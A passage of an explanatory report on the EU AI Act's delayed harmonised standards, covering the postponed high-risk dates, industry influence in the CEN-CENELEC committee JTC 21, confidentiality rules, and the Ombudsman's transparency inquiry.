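Two weeks later, the CEN and CENELEC boards adopted exceptional measures to deliver the main standards by the end of 2026. One lets a draft skip the formal vote after a successful enquiry. The boards also asked JTC 21 to have a small drafting group finish six of the most delayed drafts. The group would consist of experts already active in the committee, and the working groups would receive its texts for information and final comments before the enquiry. In its announcement, CEN-CENELEC called the measures temporary and stressed that all national members and stakeholders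 could still comment at enquiry.

The leaders of several AI standards projects wrote to CEN and CENELEC to object that handing the drafts to handpicked experts broke the organisations' internal rules and the core principles of standardisation, according to MLex's *Leading EU AI standard-setters ask to reinstate consensus-driven process* (2025). The fast-tracked drafts covered trustworthiness, datasets and bias, where technical choices affect fundamental rights most directly. Experts who could previously contest a clause as it was being written would now see it only when the text was nearly complete. JTC 21's chair responded with an implementation plan that took the concerns into account, ETUC reported, and the Commission supported the acceleration.

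### The new dates

The EU adopted the postponement on 8 July 2026 and published it on 24 July. It entered into force on 27 July, six days before the high-risk rules would have started to apply (A&amp;O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026)). The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the date for the listed uses by 16 months, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and the date for AI in regulated products by a year, from August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

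The regulation cites the late standards and the late appointment of national authorities as reasons for the delay. Industry had made both arguments, but so had some governments. DLA Piper (2025) described a Polish-led initiative in June 2025 to pause the Act while standards were missing, and in October Denmark's digital minister publicly defended a pause (Agence Europe's *Danish Presidency of Council of EU still pushing for regulatory pause*). It is therefore difficult to say how much of the delay was due to lobbying.

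The final law replaced the Commission's early trigger with fixed dates, as DIGITALEUROPE and BDI had requested. It did not delay the rules until the standards were ready, remove the option of common specifications, or pause the duties on general-purpose models, which had applied since August 2025. DIGITALEUROPE had warned that combining the delay with other amendments would crowd out substantive reform, but the combined law did move machinery from the Act's direct requirements to its own sector's legislation, as the association had sought. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) considers the changes more cosmetic than real and argues that the EU mostly gained time.

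JTC 21 had published only one of its standards for the AI Act, EN 18286 on quality management, by 21 October 2026, when the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025) was last updated. The others were still in development. The Commission had already extended the original deadline, to August 2026 according to the committee's secretariat or August 2025 according to the briefing, and the committee missed both dates. The risk management standard, prEN 18228, will also miss the end-of-2026 target if the March 2027 forecast is right.

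If the Commission cited that standard as soon as it came out, providers of hiring tools would have eight or nine months to apply it. That is more than the six months small firms asked for, but less than the 12 that DIGITALEUROPE considers necessary. If the standard is delayed further, the rules will still apply from 2 December 2027 unless the EU changes the law again.

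## Do large companies dominate the committee?

In *Bias baked in*, Corporate Europe Observatory claimed that business outnumbers all other interests in JTC 21 and that a few large technology companies, most of them American, dominate the committee's work. A headcount can test the first claim, but the second needs evidence that those companies have more influence than their numbers suggest.

### Counting the members

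CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of JTC 21's members, and the committee's secretariat did not answer a request for one. Corporate Europe Observatory therefore looked for members by searching LinkedIn for variations of "JTC21". It also included people if someone else's post clearly described them as members, and found a few more through sources such as conference profiles. It interviewed more than ten people active in European AI standardisation, some of them anonymously.

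The search produced 143 names.

| Employer | People identified | Share of sample |
|---|---|---|
| Corporations | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Academia and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| All others (by subtraction) | 29 | 20% |

Corporate Europe Observatory reached its headline figure of 55% by adding corporations and consultancies together. Corporations alone made up 38% of the sample, or 54 people. More than half of these people worked for European companies, and "nearly a quarter" worked for US corporations, which is about 13 people, or 9% of the sample.

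Microsoft, IBM and Huawei each had four current employees on the committee, Amazon had two and Google at least one. Together these five companies employed about a tenth of the people identified, and another 11 had previously worked for one of them. At least two members also worked for DIGITALEUROPE.

The European Commission told Corporate Europe Observatory in January 2025 that more than 200 experts had registered, so the search missed at least 57 of them. Corporate Europe Observatory saw no reason to think that some kinds of member were more likely than others to declare their membership online, and several of its sources found the list accurate. But consultants have a commercial reason to advertise committee work, so LinkedIn may over-represent them. If JTC 21 had exactly 200 members, the true share of corporations and consultancies could be anywhere from 39% to 68%, depending on who the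 missing 57 were.

The sample alone therefore doesn't prove that business had a majority, but the Commission acknowledged in the same January 2025 response that industry "still represents the majority of participants". It called this a functional feature of highly technical standards.

### The committee's own survey

In February 2026, however, the Commission told the Ombudsman that civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and "independents" make up more than half of JTC 21's experts. It cited the results of a questionnaire about members' backgrounds, which the committee's task group on inclusiveness had launched on 14 March 2025.

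Both statements can be true. The Commission had no official figures in January 2025, and the membership may have changed by the time of the survey. The difference could also come from the category of "independents", which the Commission did not define and which a self-employed consultant might well choose. Of the 143 people in Corporate Europe Observatory's sample, 65 worked for neither a corporation nor a consultancy. If seven of the 24 consultants had described themselves as independent, the non-industry group would have grown to 72, a narrow majority.

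ETUC reported in June 2025 that the survey had asked experts for their country, gender, represented interest and past experience, and that the results would appear in a later newsletter. The Commission's reply gives neither a response rate nor a figure for each category. The results are on CEN-CENELEC's online platform, which requires a login, so the public can't check how many experts answered. The survey would overstate the share of civil society experts if they were more willing than company employees to answer questions about inclusiveness.

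The survey is too opaque to refute the claim of a business majority, but it makes the claim less certain. By either count, the large US technology companies employ only a small minority of the experts, so the charge that they dominate JTC 21 depends on how much influence those employees have.

### How a few companies could gain more influence

A multinational can join the national standards body of every EU country where it has a branch, as Camille Dornier, formerly of BEUC, told Corporate Europe Observatory. Its employees can then enter JTC 21 through several countries. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, who took part in standardisation for a long time, said that if he were a large company, he would send his best people to Germany and France "and then echo everywhere".

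Dornier had seen an expert defend a comment by a colleague from the same company who represented another country. An anonymous expert described people from seven countries who voiced very similar opinions and turned out to have the same line manager. In a working group that decides by consensus, this can make one company's view look like agreement among several countries. Dornier's account, given under her own name, is good evidence that the practice exists. Neither she nor the anonymous expert named a company or a clause that changed as a result, so it is unclear how often the practice works.

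Another anonymous expert recalled meetings where they had been the only European, or the only person representing a European interest. This is hard to reconcile with a sample in which most corporate members came from European companies. It may be true of particular meetings, since not all registered members attend.

Better evidence comes from the few national bodies that publish the membership of their mirror committees. In France, industry held more than half the seats, including several each for Microsoft, Amazon, Huawei and IBM, while civil society held 4%. In the UK, whose standards body still takes part in European standardisation, more than half of the 89 members also came from industry, and two came from civil society. In the Netherlands, 30 of the 52 members came from industry.

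These figures come from the standards bodies' own lists, so they are more reliable than the LinkedIn search. They show that business can outnumber other interests where the votes are decided, but not that Big Tech can. In the UK, for example, large corporations of every kind made up about a quarter of the committee. The figures also cover only three countries, which is too few to generalize to the rest of Europe.

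Membership lists may understate the influence of companies that can pay people to work on the standards. An anonymous officer on one national committee said that about 20 people follow the work in practice and at most five write the standards. The officer did not say who employed the writers. Hallensleben, then JTC 21's chair, said that large corporations typically have more resources than non-profit participants, "even when the latter mobilise everything they can". Experts usually pay their own travel and hotel costs.

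Resources matter most at the start of drafting. According to Shrishak, a project often begins with an empty page and an open call for contributions. A company that already has an internal policy on, say, testing for bias can submit it and set the terms of the discussion. University researchers and small firms are less likely to have one ready.

### Microsoft, Amazon and the consultants

Microsoft has the most visible position of any company. Corporate Europe Observatory found that Microsoft employees regularly lead at least three national delegations, including Ireland's. This doesn't give Microsoft control of those delegations' votes, because the rules require a head of delegation to present the position that the national committee agreed by consensus.

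Leading a delegation still has advantages. The head usually has time to follow the whole programme, and colleagues tend to give weight to the head's opinion before the national position is settled. One anonymous JTC 21 expert said a delegate can also influence a meeting without breaking the rules, such as by asking a clarifying question at the right moment or abstaining in a way that prompts others to object. These are ordinary negotiating skills, but few organisations could use them in three delegations at once.

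In February 2024, shortly before the AI Act was adopted, Microsoft and the Irish standards body jointly hosted JTC 21's plenary at Microsoft's Dublin office. Amazon sponsored the plenary in Turin that November. When Corporate Europe Observatory asked whether the Dublin meeting involved a conflict of interest, the European Commission replied that national bodies take turns hosting and can choose the venue, and that the next plenary was at a university in Bath. Hosting may earn a company goodwill and contacts, but there is no published evidence that it affected a decision.

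Consultants are harder to assess. Deloitte and Ernst & Young each have several representatives in JTC 21. At meetings, participants learn only an expert's name and country, and consultants do not have to disclose who is paying them. Some of Corporate Europe Observatory's sources suggested that large companies hire consultants to speak for them in countries where they have no office. The sources named no client, so this remains an allegation, but without disclosure outsiders cannot rule it out.

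Ernst & Young had a second role in European standardisation, because the Commission had previously used the firm to assess draft standards. The Commission said Ernst & Young would not assess the AI standards, and has since decided to use its own staff.

### The case for industry's role

The Commission argues that turning legal requirements into technical specifications takes people who know the technology, and that companies are the main users of the resulting standards. This is a good argument for giving industry a large role. Engineers who build AI systems know which tests are feasible and which logs are useful, and companies could ignore a voluntary standard they found unworkable. But the argument doesn't establish how many seats any one company should have, or why the public shouldn't know who holds them.

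The Commission did not ask ETSI, the European standards organisation for telecommunications, to write the standards, reportedly because it thought US and Chinese companies had become dominant there.

Small Business Standards convenes the working group responsible for prEN 18228 and the standards on quality management and conformity assessment, which is the best reply to the charge that Big Tech dominates the work on risk management. Corporate Europe Observatory itself wrote that convenors in the international AI committee have significant power because they determine the consensus. If the same is true of JTC 21, an organisation for small firms holds one of its most powerful posts. JTC 21 also wrote its own quality management standard despite the reported push for ISO/IEC 42001.

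Small Business Standards represents businesses, and a small company that sells a hiring tool may want the freedom to set its own risk limits, just as Microsoft does. The group's role is evidence that large companies don't control the committee, but it doesn't represent job applicants.

### Consumers, workers and small firms

The other three Annex III organisations represent people outside business. ANEC, the consumer organisation, has experts in all of JTC 21's working groups. ETUC leads the task group on inclusiveness, which JTC 21 created in January 2023 after ETUC and Small Business Standards proposed it. ECOS, the environmental organisation, mainly monitors the work. Other civil society groups also take part, including the children's rights organisation 5Rights, the equality network Equinet and Algorithm Audit. The Commission says that clearly more experts from such groups take part than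 in the standards work for other safety laws.

The EU pays for much of this participation. The European Commission put its average yearly grants at €1.65 million for Small Business Standards, €1.37 million for ANEC, €833,000 for ECOS and €366,000 for ETUC. The total, about €4.2 million, covers standardisation of every kind, not only AI. A Commission evaluation in June 2025 found that EU funding mostly offsets the organisations' costs, but that they struggle with long procedures and uneven participation at national level.

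The weakness at national level matters because these organisations have no vote, so they can persuade a working group and still lose when the national bodies decide. ANEC has started to address this with money from a private fund, the European AI & Society Fund. ETUC reported that in June 2025 ANEC's AI task force had nine members from eight countries and was preparing them to become active in their national mirror committees.

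Access takes time as well as money. One expert from a non-profit told Corporate Europe Observatory that it took nine months to get access to documents, while some corporate participants had worked in standardisation for 20 years. Even so, the civil society and independent experts the Observatory interviewed said they were improving the protection of fundamental rights. Their account suggests that large companies do not completely control the committee, though they may have more influence than any other group of similar size because they can afford to be present at every stage.

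### What the confidentiality rules hide

The public cannot resolve much of this dispute because it does not know who the experts work for. Corporate Europe Observatory quoted the CEN and CENELEC code of conduct as forbidding participants from revealing each other's identity or affiliation. The full rule, which the European Commission reproduced for the Ombudsman, applies only when a participant uses information that is not in the official minutes, and it allows disclosure with consent. But the expert from the non-profit believed the rules were broad enough to forbid even discussing who sits on the committee.

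Under the rules, only the bodies involved in the work can access working documents. Meeting minutes and the list of members are on the internal platform, but the list shows only which national body appointed each expert, not who employs them. The Commission can see this list but says it has no official statistics on how many experts come from industry, consultancies or civil society. It therefore relies on the committee's own survey to judge whether the membership is balanced.

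In January 2025 the Commission defended the restrictions, citing data protection and copyright. It added that anyone interested could register with their national body and ask to take part. Organisations with enough staff and money can do this, but it doesn't help a journalist or a voter, and anyone who joins must accept the confidentiality rules.

CEN and CENELEC say they have done more than usual to inform the public about the AI standards. They point to JTC 21's website, its LinkedIn group and the ETUC newsletter, which had about 500 subscribers. These sources show which drafts are progressing and when votes are due, but not who argued for what.

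### The Ombudsman's inquiry

Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman on 16 July 2025. It wanted the Commission to apply rules on transparency and balanced membership similar to those for its own expert groups, which advise it on policy and legislation. The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened case 1974/2025/MIK on 26 September. In her opening letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she put 13 questions to the Commission. She also asked to inspect a list of JTC 21's members and their affiliations. The Commission had told Corporate Europe Observatory that it was not responsible for the content of the standards or how the standards bodies produced them. Anjinho found this difficult to reconcile with recent case law.

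The Commission replied on 12 February 2026 and refused to apply the expert-group rules to JTC 21. Those rules require experts to declare that they have no conflict of interest. The Commission argued that this requirement would exclude companies that provide AI systems and deprive the committee of their expertise. It also said that CEN and CENELEC are private bodies whose procedures are internal matters, and that someone would have to assess how disclosure would affect their business model.

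The objection about conflicts of interest is sound, but it applies to only part of the proposal, because publishing an expert's employer or a consultant's clients would not exclude anyone. The concern about the business model is more plausible for drafts, which resemble the standards the bodies sell, than for a list of names and employers.

In a letter dated 30 April, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), the European Ombudsman, Anjinho, accepted that the Commission had clarified how it monitors the work, but said important issues remained over transparency. She noted that the Court, in the 2024 ruling that the Commission had read as covering only finished standards, took no position on whether there might be an overriding public interest in disclosing agendas, minutes and lists of participants. She asked for a meeting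 before 16 June to discuss whether the Commission could legally require more openness from the standards bodies.

Ombudsman Anjinho closed the case on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration. According to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, meaningfully reviewed standards before approving them, and was working to increase civil society's participation. But Anjinho encouraged the Commission to use the means at its disposal to get the standards bodies to make their procedures more transparent, and made a series of suggestions. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) announced the request on 27 November.

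The outcome of the Ombudsman's inquiry supports both the Commission's claim that it supervises the process and Corporate Europe Observatory's claim that the process should be more open. It does not establish whether large companies dominate JTC 21, because the Ombudsman investigates EU institutions, not private standards bodies. Her suggestions do not bind the Commission.

A change in the law could go further by requiring standards bodies to publish their experts' employers and clients. In October 2026 the Commission proposed new rules on standardisation that it said would speed up the work and widen participation for smaller firms, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026). The proposal would replace the 2012 regulation that gives the Annex III organisations their status, according to Adach's *Revision of Standardisation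 Regulation 1025/2012* (2026). The European Parliament and the member states could add the publication requirement during negotiations.
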